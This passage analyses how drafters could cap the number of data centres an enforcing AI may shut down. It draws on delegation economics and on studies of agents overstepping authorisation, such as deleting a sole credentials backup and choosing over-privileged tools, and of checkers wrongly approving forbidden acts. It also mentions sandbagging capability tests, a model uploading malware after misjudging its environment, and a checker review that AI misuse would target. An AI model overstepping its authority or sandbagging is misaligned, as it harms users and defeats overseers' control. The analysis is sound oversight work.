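Giving the AI more kinds of power than it needs is riskier than giving it too much of one kind, because powers can be combined. Raising the limit on closures enlarges one power, but adding a new kind of power creates a possible combination with every power the AI already has. Five kinds of power make 10 pairs and ten kinds make 45, before counting larger groups. Each addition may look reasonable. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI perform well in its first domain and hand it more domains, each by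 a proper democratic decision, until the lower institutions have lost much of their authority.

Drafters can guard against some combinations by limiting an outcome as well as the AI's actions. For example, they could require that no site go without power for more than 60 days unless an inspector has confirmed a banned run there. This would block the scheduling trick and any method of cutting the power that the breakers don't record. It would not protect a company whose site has power but whose bank has stopped lending to it.

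## Test how reliably the purpose test is applied

Below the ceiling, only the purpose test can stop a wrongful closure, so the margin drafters can accept depends on how often the test works. Suppose that in a typical year the AI tries to use all its spare closures on sites with no banned run. If the purpose test stops nine in ten of these attempts, about 2 of 22 succeed under a ceiling of 26, and about 12 of 116 under a ceiling of 120. If it stops only half, 11 and 58 succeed. Drafters who could tolerate five wrongful closures could therefore accept a margin of 50 sites if the test stops nine in ten attempts, but only 10 if it stops half. These figures are averages, and if every attempt rests on the same false evidence and the test misses it, all of them succeed.

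The test can also block a closure that would have stopped a banned run, which does the same harm as a ceiling that is too low. Drafters need to know how often it wrongly allows closures and how often it wrongly blocks them.

They need both rates for two judges, the AI and a separate checker. The AI applies the purpose test to itself whenever it decides to shut a site, and the checker, human or machine, may apply it again before the power goes off. Researchers have tested AI systems in both roles, though on tasks involving files, emails and refunds.

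### When the agent judges its own acts

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents given harmless requests did more than the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four tested products deleted the backup.

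The benchmark has 500 scenarios, which the researchers used for about 7,500 runs. They first tried each scenario with scripts that imitated cautious, moderate and overeager agents, and kept it only if the overeager script broke more limits than the cautious one. Fixed rules then scored each run from a record of the agent's actions. The table shows how often agents overstepped for the three models run in all four products.

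| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Drafters therefore need to test the whole system that will hold the power, since a result for the model alone could be badly wrong. The measured rates of overstepping are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were acceptable, and all of these acceptable runs came from one type of scenario.

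Stating the limits in the request helped, but it is unclear how much. On a separate set of 76 scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the user consented to raised one model's rate in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. On the main set, where other features of the requests also varied, the effect for that model was only 2.6 percentage points. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent given such a statement can match its actions to the text without working out what the user would allow. An enforcing AI will face cases its mandate does not spell out, so a test that spells them out would make its judgement look better than it is.

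*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a narrower power when a broader one would also do the job. The researchers wrote "skills", which are instructions for doing a type of task, and tools for carrying them out, and ranked both in five levels of privilege that the models could not see. Ten models first picked a skill for each of 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. Their failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7%, and most failures involved choosing a more privileged skill than necessary. For another 1,543 requests, the researchers assigned the skill and supplied a document stating its limits, and the models chose the tools. Failure rates then ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

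The models chose the wrong skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the wording of the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a broader scope than the task needed.

The standard in FORTIS is strict. The first task's prompt did not ask for the least privileged skill, and in the second task, naming one tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as a failure even if the skill allowed that tool. The models also never used the tools they named. FORTIS therefore shows that models choose more authority than a task needs, which is less serious than abusing it. But an enforcing AI that blacked out a whole campus to stop a run in one building would be making the same mistake.

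Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often overall than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

### Vague purposes and spare permissions

In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how overreach grows as requests become vaguer. An agent asked for a bank balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. They gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. The models called close to the minimum number of tools for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many for vague ones.

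The researchers suggest a simple explanation. Let θ be the probability that an act is needed, c₋ the cost of omitting a needed act, and c₊ the cost of an unneeded one. Acting has a lower expected cost than not acting when θc₋ > (1 − θ)c₊, which gives

θ > c₊ / (c₋ + c₊).

Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to interpret the results and do not claim that the models calculate it. But it also applies to deciding whether to close a site. If missing a banned run is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful closure, the AI should act above 1/2.5, or 40% confidence. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. In the earlier example of 60 suspects, each at 40%, any ratio above 1.5 would justify closing all of them. If the purpose test is only that "closures must serve to stop banned runs", the AI has to choose this ratio, so the drafters should choose it themselves.

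In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models lists of permitted tools. When the list held only the necessary tools, the models made almost no unneeded calls and still included 95% of the needed ones. When the researchers added spare tools, unneeded calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spares. If an enforcing AI behaved the same way, a larger margin would cause more wrongful closures in ordinary years, even if nobody meant any harm.

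This may not happen with closures, because the spare tools were different kinds of lookup, all related to the request, whereas a margin of 22 allows more of the same act. When the researchers varied the number of available tools, without a list of permitted ones, overreach rose as the number grew from 4 to 24 and then levelled off.

Requiring models to give reasons for their tool calls made them call more tools, unless they also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify. On the moderate and vague requests, four models called 2.28 times the minimum number of tools. The ratio rose to 2.42 when the models had to justify each planned call from the user's words. It fell to 1.74 when they had to remove unjustified calls, and to 1.68 when they had to do both, although the share of needed tools they called dropped from 94% to 89%. A mandate that makes the AI record its reasons should therefore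 also require it, or somebody else, to strike out the closures that lack good reasons.

### How the standard changes the rate

Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of the unneeded calls, and the judges considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For vague requests, the wanted share was 15.6%. Some of the measured overreach was therefore help that the user would have welcomed.

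*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the choice of standard affects the result. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets (2,211 runs). Each task had a list of changes the user had authorised, and by default almost any other change counted as a violation. The researchers then rescored the same runs by more lenient standards.

| What counts as a violation | Runs with a violation |
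|---|---|
| Any unauthorised change (default) | 15.2% |
| The same, but forgiving extra changes to an item the user had authorised the agent to change | 13.3% |
| Only unauthorised changes visible outside the organisation | 7.6% |

In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then commented on an internal ticket about the same problem. A careful assistant might well have written that comment, which is a violation under the default standard but not under the most lenient one.

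Three people judged 106 of the changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. The researchers chose the sample to cover every type of task, so the share of contested changes may differ in ordinary use. No checker can be reliably right where the people who define the right answer cannot agree on it, so a figure such as "99% reliable" can only describe the cases with an agreed answer.

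The choice of standard matters less for comparing systems than for setting a margin, which requires the violation rate itself. Under the default standard, the worst model had a violation rate of 25.9% and the best 5.5%. Under the most lenient standard, the same two models had rates of 14.4% and 2.5%. States may disagree, for example, about closing a site before a banned run has started. Drafters should settle such cases in the mandate where possible. For the rest, they should calculate the test's error rate under each reading that a member state might seriously hold, and base the margin on the highest rate.

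Violations were most common when requests were ambiguous. The models were instructed to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks they made a change without asking first. The violation rate on the other tasks was 8.4%. In a smaller trial with three models, an instruction to confirm before riskier changes reduced violations by 52% to 71%, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An enforcing AI that stops to ask would also lose time, and the banned run might finish while it waits.

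### When a separate checker judges

A checker has to recognise that the same act may be lawful in one context and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the act fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is lawful while the agent's delegated authority is active and forbidden after somebody revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a checker that approves everything or refuses everything gets half the versions wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186.

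The researchers tested eight checkers on 160 of these cases. Two of them, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged every case correctly. The other six made mistakes. One approved 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. Another approved 72, because it screens for harmful content and a forbidden refund looks harmless. Three more approved 6 to 17 forbidden requests and refused 8 to 15 lawful ones.

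Even a perfect score on a small test can't rule out a low rate of wrong approvals. With no wrong approvals in 80 independent forbidden cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. These 80 cases were not independent, because they came from 40 scenarios. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, drafters would need about 300 independent forbidden cases with no wrong approvals.

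A harder set of 1,215 requests came from published examples for two access-control systems, whose own software supplies the right answers. The two checkers that had scored perfectly did worse on this set, and Safeguard did much worse.

| Checker | Wrong approvals (of 448 forbidden) | Right approvals (of 767 lawful) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
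| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

In the last row, a request is approved only if both checkers approve it. Adding Safeguard prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 lawful requests, which is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more harm than 171 wrong refusals. That would be hard to defend for an enforcing AI, since each wrong refusal lets a banned run continue. The published examples may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the scores are too high.

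Counting only the forbidden acts that a checker prevents can be misleading. In one run, the checker, Qwen3.5-9B, had to fill in a long structured review, and none of the 80 forbidden requests went ahead. The checker refused only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because it blocks any request for which the checker gives no usable answer. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, the checker still stopped all 80 forbidden requests and let 71 lawful ones through.

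Drafters could build similar pairs for closures. Two files might describe the same site with the same power use, but the operator's exemption is valid in one and expired last month in the other. Drafters should record wrong approvals, wrong refusals and unusable answers separately.

### What each layer adds

Noyan measured how much a permission ceiling and a judgement of context reduce an agent's access, separately and together. The baseline was an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task, with riskier permissions given more weight. A fixed ceiling for each department removed 27.9% of this weighted access. Noyan's small trained model, which predicted what each request needed, removed 84.2%. The two together removed 84.4%.

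These figures count every permission removed, including ones the task needed. Adding the ceiling to the model raised the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission from 21% to 23%. The ceiling removed only two permissions the model had granted, and the tasks needed both.

However, every request in the test was honest. The ceiling is meant for cases where someone has deceived or bypassed the model, and then the ceiling's 27.9% is the only protection left. Noyan shows this with a third layer, which bans certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. This layer removed nothing while the model was working. When the model was not working, the layer reduced the weighted access that the ceilings allowed in three of the six departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of those tasks needed only one permission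 of the banned pair, so a rule that applied only when an agent tried to use both might let most of them through, though Noyan did not test one.

Raising an enforcing AI's ceiling may be unsafe even if the ceiling has gone years without preventing a wrongful closure. The purpose test may have been working throughout, and the drafters need the ceiling in case the test fails. They should estimate the ceiling's value by assuming that the purpose test has failed and counting the closures the AI could still make.

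### From office work to enforcement

These tests differ from enforcement most in their evidence. Jing and colleagues' checkers read files that are true by design, so they only have to work out what the files permit. In enforcement, whether a closure serves the treaty depends on facts that the operator or the AI may misreport. A checker that reads permissions perfectly would still approve a wrongful closure if the file contained convincing false evidence. Noyan argues that a weak model can supervise a much stronger agent because it only has to read the user's request, but that this does not extend to judging the agent's own output. An enforcing AI starts most closures itself, so its checker would usually have to judge the AI's account instead of reading a user's request.

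The share of wrongful requests will differ too, and nobody knows what it will be for an enforcing AI. Suppose a checker approves 95% of rightful closures and 10% of wrongful ones. If half the proposed closures are wrongful, as in the 160-case test, about one approved closure in ten is wrongful. If one proposed closure in twenty is wrongful, about one approved closure in 180 is.

Jing and colleagues' checkers also judge one request at a time. Each closure in a series might look justified on its own, even if every closed site belongs to a rival of the same company, so drafters should have the checker review the pattern of closures as well as each new one.

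Finally, these tests mostly measure carelessness, because the requests were harmless and the agents had no evident reason to seek power. An AI that wanted to misuse its closures would concentrate on the kind of case its checker judges least accurately, so a success rate averaged over all kinds would overstate the protection. If the checker stops 99% of wrongful closures overall but only 50% of those that the AI defends as preventing a future run, drafters should use the 50% rate to calculate the margin.

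## Calculate the ceiling

Drafters can calculate a ceiling from a forecast of need, an error rate for the purpose test, and a judgment of how serious each of two kinds of mistake would be. The simplest method sets the ceiling the way a shopkeeper decides how much stock to order. A second method, from economics, allows for an AI that always seeks slightly more power than the job requires.

### The shortage rule

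Let s be the harm from each site that the AI legitimately needs to shut but may not, and u the yearly harm from each permitted closure that it doesn't need. The ceiling is C, and the drafters are wondering whether to raise it by one. If need turns out to exceed C, the extra closure prevents harm s. Otherwise it is one more spare permission and costs u. Raising the ceiling is worthwhile as long as

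s × P(need > C) > u × P(need ≤ C).

The two sides balance when

P(need ≤ C) = s / (s + u).

Economists call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who has to decide each morning how many papers to buy. The more a lost sale costs compared with an unsold paper, the more papers the seller should stock.

If a shortage is 19 times as harmful as a spare permission, the ceiling should be high enough in 95% of years. That takes about 15 sites under the lognormal forecast and 19 under the Pareto, which are 11 and 15 more than the expected need of four. If a shortage is 99 times as harmful, the ceiling should be high enough in 99% of years. That takes about 26 sites under the lognormal forecast and 54 under the Pareto, which are 22 and 50 more than the expected need.

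The harm from a spare permission comes mainly from misuse, so the drafters can estimate it from tests of the purpose test:

u = a × (1 − t) × w.

Here w is the harm from one wrongful closure, t is the share of wrongful attempts that the purpose test stops, and a is the chance that the AI tries to misuse a given spare closure during the year. Suppose a missed banned run is 1.9 times as harmful as a wrongful closure, and the AI tries to misuse every spare closure every year, so a is 1.

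| Wrongful attempts stopped | Shortage cost to spare cost | Ceiling, lognormal | Ceiling, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.8 to 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 in 10 | 19 to 1 | 15 | 19 |
| 99 in 100 | 190 to 1 | 31 | 84 |

The choice between the two forecasts matters a great deal if the purpose test is very good, but hardly at all if it is poor, because the ceiling then has to be low under either forecast. An AI that attempts misuse a tenth as often has the same effect on the ceiling as a test that lets through a tenth as many attempts. But the drafters can measure the share of attempts the test lets through (t) before they grant any power, whereas they would be guessing at how often the AI will attempt misuse (a).

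States that cannot agree on how much worse a missed run is than a spare permission can work backwards from a proposed ceiling. A state that wants a ceiling of 60 is treating a missed run as about 2,800 times as harmful as a spare permission if it believes the lognormal forecast, but only about 115 times as harmful if it believes the Pareto forecast. Asking the state which ratio it means is more useful than arguing over whether 60 sounds high.

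The rule also assumes that need does not change with the ceiling. In the earlier example, starting decoy runs benefited the state until the ceiling reached 54. Drafters who expect decoys should also calculate that figure and use it if it is higher than the rule's result.

### An AI that always wants a little more

The shortage rule treats need and misuse as separate, but an AI might exaggerate the need a little every time, shutting twelve sites when ten would do. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of this problem in the 1970s. A principal has to rely on an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot use payments to correct the difference and can only choose which actions to permit.

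The permitted set can have gaps. Drafters could permit up to ten closures or exactly 60, but an AI that needed twelve would then have to choose between too few and far too many. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek found that a range without gaps is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Amador and Bagwell extended the theory to more general preferences in 2013.

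In the standard textbook case, the true need x is a fraction of the most that could ever be necessary, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The AI sees x exactly and uses an amount of power y. The drafters' loss is (y − x)², so large errors in either direction are much worse than small ones. The AI prefers y to equal x + b, where b is its bias. Under a ceiling C, it uses x + b or C, whichever is smaller.

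When need is below C − b, the AI does what it wants and the loss is b². When need is above C − b, the AI stops at the ceiling and the loss is (C − x)². The expected loss is therefore

L(C) = b²(C − b) + ∫ (C − x)² dx, with x running from C − b to 1,

which works out as

L(C) = b²C + (1 − C)³/3 − 2b³/3.

Its slope is b² − (1 − C)², which is zero at

**C = 1 − b.**

This holds for any bias up to one half. For a bias of 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9.

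| Ceiling (bias 0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.8 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6 | 0.0267 |

With the ceiling of 0.9, the AI reaches its limit whenever need exceeds 0.8, which happens in 20% of cases. In half of those, or 10% of all cases, the true need is above 0.9 and the ceiling blocks power the AI should have.

The best ceiling, 0.9, blocks some real need. Raising it would help when need is above 0.9, but would also let the AI exaggerate further when need is between 0.8 and 0.9. These effects cancel exactly at a ceiling of 0.9, because that is the average need in the cases where the AI reaches it. If the average were higher than the ceiling, the drafters should raise the ceiling, and if it were lower, they should reduce it.

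A ceiling of 0.8 is no better than having none, and anything lower is worse. In general, for a bias b of up to one third, any ceiling below 1 − 2b is worse than none. Exaggeration never causes a loss greater than b², or 0.01 here, whereas an AI capped at 0.6 when need is 1 causes a loss of 0.16.

The best ceiling removes only 13% of the loss when the bias is 0.1, and 40% when it is 0.3. At a bias of 0.5, the best ceiling is also 0.5 and the AI always acts at the ceiling, so the drafters are in effect giving it a fixed instruction that ignores its information. A small known bias is therefore a reason to set a generous ceiling, since the drafters gain little by getting the figure exactly right and lose a lot by setting it much too low.

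A ceiling of 1 − b is high enough with probability 1 − b. Under the shortage rule, choosing it amounts to treating a unit of shortage as (1 − b)/b times as bad as a unit of excess. The ratio is 9 when the bias b is 0.1 and 19 when it is 0.05.

### Whether real tariff ceilings follow the theory

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise their tariffs above agreed ceilings, but may charge less. *Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015) used these ceilings to test a version of the delegation model. In this version, need is the pressure on a government to protect a domestic industry, which changes over time and which other governments cannot observe. Bias comes from market power. When a country that buys much of the world's supply of a good puts a tariff on it, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business, and so bear part of the cost. The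 larger the country's share of the market, the further its preferred tariff is above the one that would be best for everyone.

Their rule for the best ceiling follows the same logic as the simple case above. The drafters of a trade agreement should raise a ceiling until the economic damage from raising it further equals the average value of protection when the government is at the ceiling. The model therefore predicts that countries with more market power will have lower ceilings and reach them more often.

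The data covered 108 members and more than 400,000 combinations of country and product. In 2007 the tariff was below its ceiling in 53% of them, exactly at it in 15%, and over it in about 3%. The other 29% had no ceiling. The 15% at the ceiling accounted for 51% of imports. The United States, the European Union and Japan were at the ceiling on nearly all products, while the median country was at it on 5% of products.

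Beshkar and colleagues found that ceilings were lower where a country's share of world imports was larger. Going from the median share to the 75th percentile lowered the ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points. Ceilings were higher in politically unstable countries, by about four percentage points for each point on a ten-point index, which fits the theory if instability makes need less predictable. Where a country had always been at its ceiling, market power made no significant difference, as the model implies when the best ceiling leaves no discretion.

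This evidence has limits. Countries negotiated these ceilings, and large markets may have lower ones because exporters bargain harder over them. The relationship remained when Beshkar and colleagues controlled for exporter concentration and the balance of concessions between countries. The index of instability is a rough stand-in for uncertain need, and it had no clear effect among developing countries alone. The researchers' model also leaves out the clauses that let countries exceed their ceilings. Most importantly, they tested whether ceilings move in the right direction, not whether any ceiling was at the right level. So although the median ceiling was 25% and the median tariff 5%, their results don't justify giving an enforcing AI five times the power it usually needs.

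Congress has put similar limits on American presidents, who tend to want lower tariffs than it does. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president negotiate cuts of up to 50%. Congress lowered the limit to 15% in 1955, with exceptions for very high tariffs, and raised it to 60% in 1974. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) gives conditions under which a limit of this form is the best one. It also cites historical accounts of presidents using less than their full authority, as they should if the limit has a margin. Like the WTO evidence, this supports the form of the limit more than any particular figure.

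### When nobody knows the bias

Drafters can use the formula C = 1 − b only if they know b, and for an enforcing AI they won't. Tests of current agents measure how often the agents overstep, not how far, and the results vary widely with the software around the model.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, solved the same simple case for an AI whose bias is uncertain. Provided that no possible bias is too large, the best ceiling is

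C = 1 − √(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the drafters' beliefs about b. If the bias is certainly 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 as before. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the mean is still 0.1 but the variance is 0.01, and the ceiling falls to 1 − √0.02, or about 0.86. Uncertainty therefore calls for a tighter ceiling even when the average bias is the same.

However, the formula understates the danger of a small chance of a very bad AI, because it averages the squared bias. Suppose the AI is 99% likely to have no bias and 1% likely to have a bias of 0.5. The average squared bias is only 0.0025, so the best ceiling is 0.95, which is looser than for an AI that always exaggerates by 0.1. If the AI does have that bias, the expected loss is about 0.15, or 18 times the loss in the earlier example.

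Offering the AI several ceilings so that its choice reveals its bias works no better here than setting a single ceiling, as Bergemann and colleagues show. The most biased AI would choose the highest ceiling on offer, which is the opposite of what the drafters want.

Capability tests can help set the ceiling, but only in some circumstances. A capable AI can deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging, whereas a weak AI cannot fake a good result. If low scores earn a higher ceiling, a capable AI will sandbag, so the drafters have to make sure that the ceiling never falls as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues find that this restriction does no harm if more capable AIs are less biased, since the drafters would want to give them more power anyway. If more capable AIs are more biased, testing is no better than setting one ceiling for all AIs. Nobody knows which is true of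 future systems. The paper is a preliminary draft and its examples are deliberately simplified, but the point about sandbagging doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Uncertain bias is also a reason to calculate a separate ceiling for each power. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that letting an AI make any decision on someone's behalf is wise only if its values are nearly identical to that person's. Drafters can tolerate much more bias in an AI that decides only whether to shut data centres than in one with general authority.

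### Long tails and very large losses

Bagwell and Amador show that when the agent has a small bias towards higher actions, a single ceiling is sure to be the best kind of limit as long as larger needs are no less likely than smaller ones. The simple case meets this condition, because a need of 0.9 is as likely as a need of 0.3. Both forecasts in the data-centre example fail it, because large peaks are rarer than small ones. A ceiling may still be the best kind of limit there, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

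The best ceiling can also change sharply when the AI's bias changes slightly. Suppose need follows the Pareto forecast but is limited to the 120 sites that exist, the loss is still squared, and the AI always tries to shut b more sites than it should. The best ceiling is then about 119 if b is 10, but about 7 if b is 11.

The jump happens because the two candidate ceilings cause nearly equal losses. An AI that is almost free to exaggerate by ten sites causes a loss of about 100 (ten squared) every year. An AI that can never shut more than seven causes an average loss of about 110, mostly from rare years with enormous shortages. At a bias of 11, the first loss rises to about 121 and the second stays the same. The lognormal forecast produces a similar jump between biases of five and six sites. Drafters can't measure an untried AI's bias to the nearest site, so they shouldn't use the delegation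 formula for a power with long-tailed need. The shortage rule at least changes gradually as its inputs change.

The shortage rule assumes that ten missed runs are ten times as bad as one. If a single completed run would be the whole catastrophe, permitting one more closure prevents it only in a year when need is exactly one more than the ceiling. If that catastrophe is 1,000 times as harmful as one spare permission, the best ceiling is about 28 under the lognormal and 33 under the Pareto. If each missed run did that much harm, the best ceiling would be 47 under the lognormal and all 120 under the Pareto.

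Surprisingly, a single, all-or-nothing catastrophe calls for a lower ceiling. In a year when 80 sites need closing, raising the ceiling from 33 to 43 still leaves 37 runs going, and any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe. But if the catastrophe is 100,000 times as harmful as a spare permission, the ceilings rise to 72 and 120. For losses on this scale, the ceiling depends almost entirely on that ratio, which nobody can estimate well.

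### A ceiling that somebody can break

All these calculations assume that the ceiling holds. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) studied trade agreements with nobody to enforce them. Each government keeps to its ceiling only while it values future cooperation more than the immediate gain from breaking its promise.

If governments care enough about the future, the best ceiling is the same as it would be with perfect enforcement. If they care somewhat less, the ceiling has to be higher, because they would break the lower one. If they care less still, they might not keep to any ceiling. The same problem arises with an AI that only promises to respect a limit. The drafters would have to set that limit near what the AI wants anyway, whereas a limit built into the breakers avoids this problem.

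Bagwell and Staiger also compared an upper limit with an exact figure that a government must charge. Governments do better with the upper limit, and they set it higher than they would set the exact figure. In the simple case above, requiring the AI to use exactly 0.5 every time would give an expected loss of 0.083, almost ten times the loss under a ceiling of 0.9. Fixing the number of closures in advance, as drafters nervous about the AI's discretion may want to do, would increase their expected loss by roughly the same factor.

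### The worst case at the ceiling

Because so many of the inputs are uncertain, drafters should also check the figure without using probabilities, by asking what the most harm is that the AI could do at the proposed ceiling if the purpose test failed completely. This check is based only on reasoning and has not been tried on a real mandate.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a designer seeks medical advice from an AI that may be trying to help or to harm. The designer cannot tell which, but can choose what facts about the patients to reveal. If a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the designer reveals only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, even a hostile AI can cause the wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. Giving the AI more influence improves the best possible outcome but worsens the worst. The paper leaves the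 designer to decide how much weight to give the worst outcome.

A ceiling on closures also limits the AI's influence, but the number of sites closed is a poor measure of harm. Suppose that 10 of the 120 data centres run hospital and payment systems, and that wrongly shutting one of these does 50 units of harm, while wrongly shutting an ordinary site does one. The average is about 5.08 units per site, so 26 wrongful closures chosen at random would do about 132 units of harm. An AI trying to do as much damage as possible would close the ten critical sites first, and its 26 closures would do 516 units.

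Now suppose that the member states could survive at most 100 units. Two critical closures would use that up, so the highest safe ceiling is two, which is below the expected need of four. No margin can solve this, because a ceiling high enough to meet need would be intolerable if the test failed, and a ceiling of two would make the AI useless in more than half of all years.

The drafters have to change the AI's power to shut sites. They could take the ten critical sites off the AI's breakers, so that only people can shut them. The worst case at a ceiling of 26 would then fall from 516 units to 26, and even a ceiling of 54 would pass easily. Inspectors would need to watch those ten sites closely, since operators would have a good reason to move banned runs there. The time limit suggested earlier for unconfirmed closures would also help, especially if the drafters cut it from 60 days to three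 and stopped the AI from shutting the same site again without confirmation. But even three days may be too long for a hospital, where a few hours without power may be enough to kill patients.

The check may also give an upper limit that falls between the two forecasts' figures. If the states could tolerate at most 30 wrongful closures, the lognormal figure of 26 would be acceptable but the Pareto figure of 54 would not. A ceiling of 30 would be too low about once in 170 years if the lognormal forecast is right, and once in 41 years if the Pareto forecast is. The states can accept that risk or redesign the power so that they can tolerate a higher ceiling.

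One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nearly every serious power has a dreadful worst case. It also leaves out the harm from missed runs, since a banned run that the AI had no permission to stop could be a catastrophe too. The drafters should therefore describe both worst cases and compare them. If only wrongful closures could be catastrophic, they should keep to the ceiling that the check allows and accept some shortages. If only missed runs could be catastrophic, they can use the shortage rule to set the figure. If both could be, changing the number of permitted closures only trades one risk of catastrophe for the other, and the drafters need a less dangerous way to stop a run, such as a device that slows the computers without cutting their power.

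## Decide what happens when the ceiling is reached

Suppose the AI already holds 26 sites shut, which is its ceiling, and finds a banned run at a 27th. The mandate could deal with this in four ways:

- **No exception.** The run continues until the AI reopens another site or people stop the run themselves.
- **Proof first.** The AI presents its evidence to somebody with authority to allow a breach, and waits for an answer.
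- **Review afterwards.** The AI shuts the site at once, and somebody judges the closure within a few days.
- **Unlawful breach.** The mandate forbids the closure, but an official shuts the site anyway and then asks the member states for forgiveness.

The drafters should choose before they settle the figure, because a ceiling that people can exceed in time needs a smaller margin.

### A ceiling without exceptions

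Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this design for a few kinds of behaviour. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 leaves most decisions to Claude's judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the probability, severity and reversibility of a harm against the benefits of acting, and warns that refusing is not automatically safe. A few "hard constraints" cover things Claude should never do. One of these, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), is not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

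Anthropic explains that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore accepts some wrong refusals and uses such rules only when the stakes are especially high. Even honesty is not one of these hard constraints, although Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

A rule without exceptions also makes a malfunction easier to recognise. If the AI may exceed 26 closures for a good enough reason, it will give a reason for every breach, and the member states will argue about whether it was good enough. If the AI may never exceed 26, they will know from a 27th closure that something has gone wrong.

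Wrong refusals matter much more for a ceiling on closures than for Claude's hard constraints. Nobody legitimately needs an AI to disempower humanity, so the expected need is zero and the ban causes almost no wrong refusals. But the need for closures will exceed 26 in some years, however good the forecast. Rules without exceptions therefore suit ceilings on the kinds of action an AI may take, such as a ban on detaining people. They also suit ceilings on amounts that would be intolerable if the purpose test failed, such as more than 30 closures in the earlier example.

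A rule that depends on the AI's own understanding can fail even if the AI never decides to break it. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The malware was gone within an hour, but the upload arguably broke a hard constraint. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude always follows its constitution. A counter on the breakers would stop a 27th closure even if the AI believed the data centre was simulated.

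### Proof before the breach

Trade agreements have long combined a ceiling with a clause that lets governments exceed it. The United States and Mexico included one in their 1942 agreement, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the WTO, later used similar wording. A government may now impose a "safeguard", a temporary barrier above its tariff ceiling, if an investigation shows that imports are seriously injuring a domestic industry.

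Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, added an escape clause to the delegation model. When a government faces little pressure to protect an industry, it chooses its own tariff below the cap. Under moderate pressure, it sets its tariff at the cap. Under severe pressure, it can pay to prove how severe the pressure is, and may then charge the tariff that is best for both countries together. Proof is worthwhile once the gain from a better tariff exceeds the cost of the investigation.

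The same idea works in the simple case used earlier, where need x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the loss is (y − x)², and the AI wants b more than it needs. Suppose that, at a cost of k, somebody can establish the true need and hold the AI to exactly that. With a ceiling of C, a breach is worth its cost once the shortfall x − C exceeds √k. For ceilings between b and 1 − √k, the expected loss is

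L(C) = (b² − k)C + a constant.

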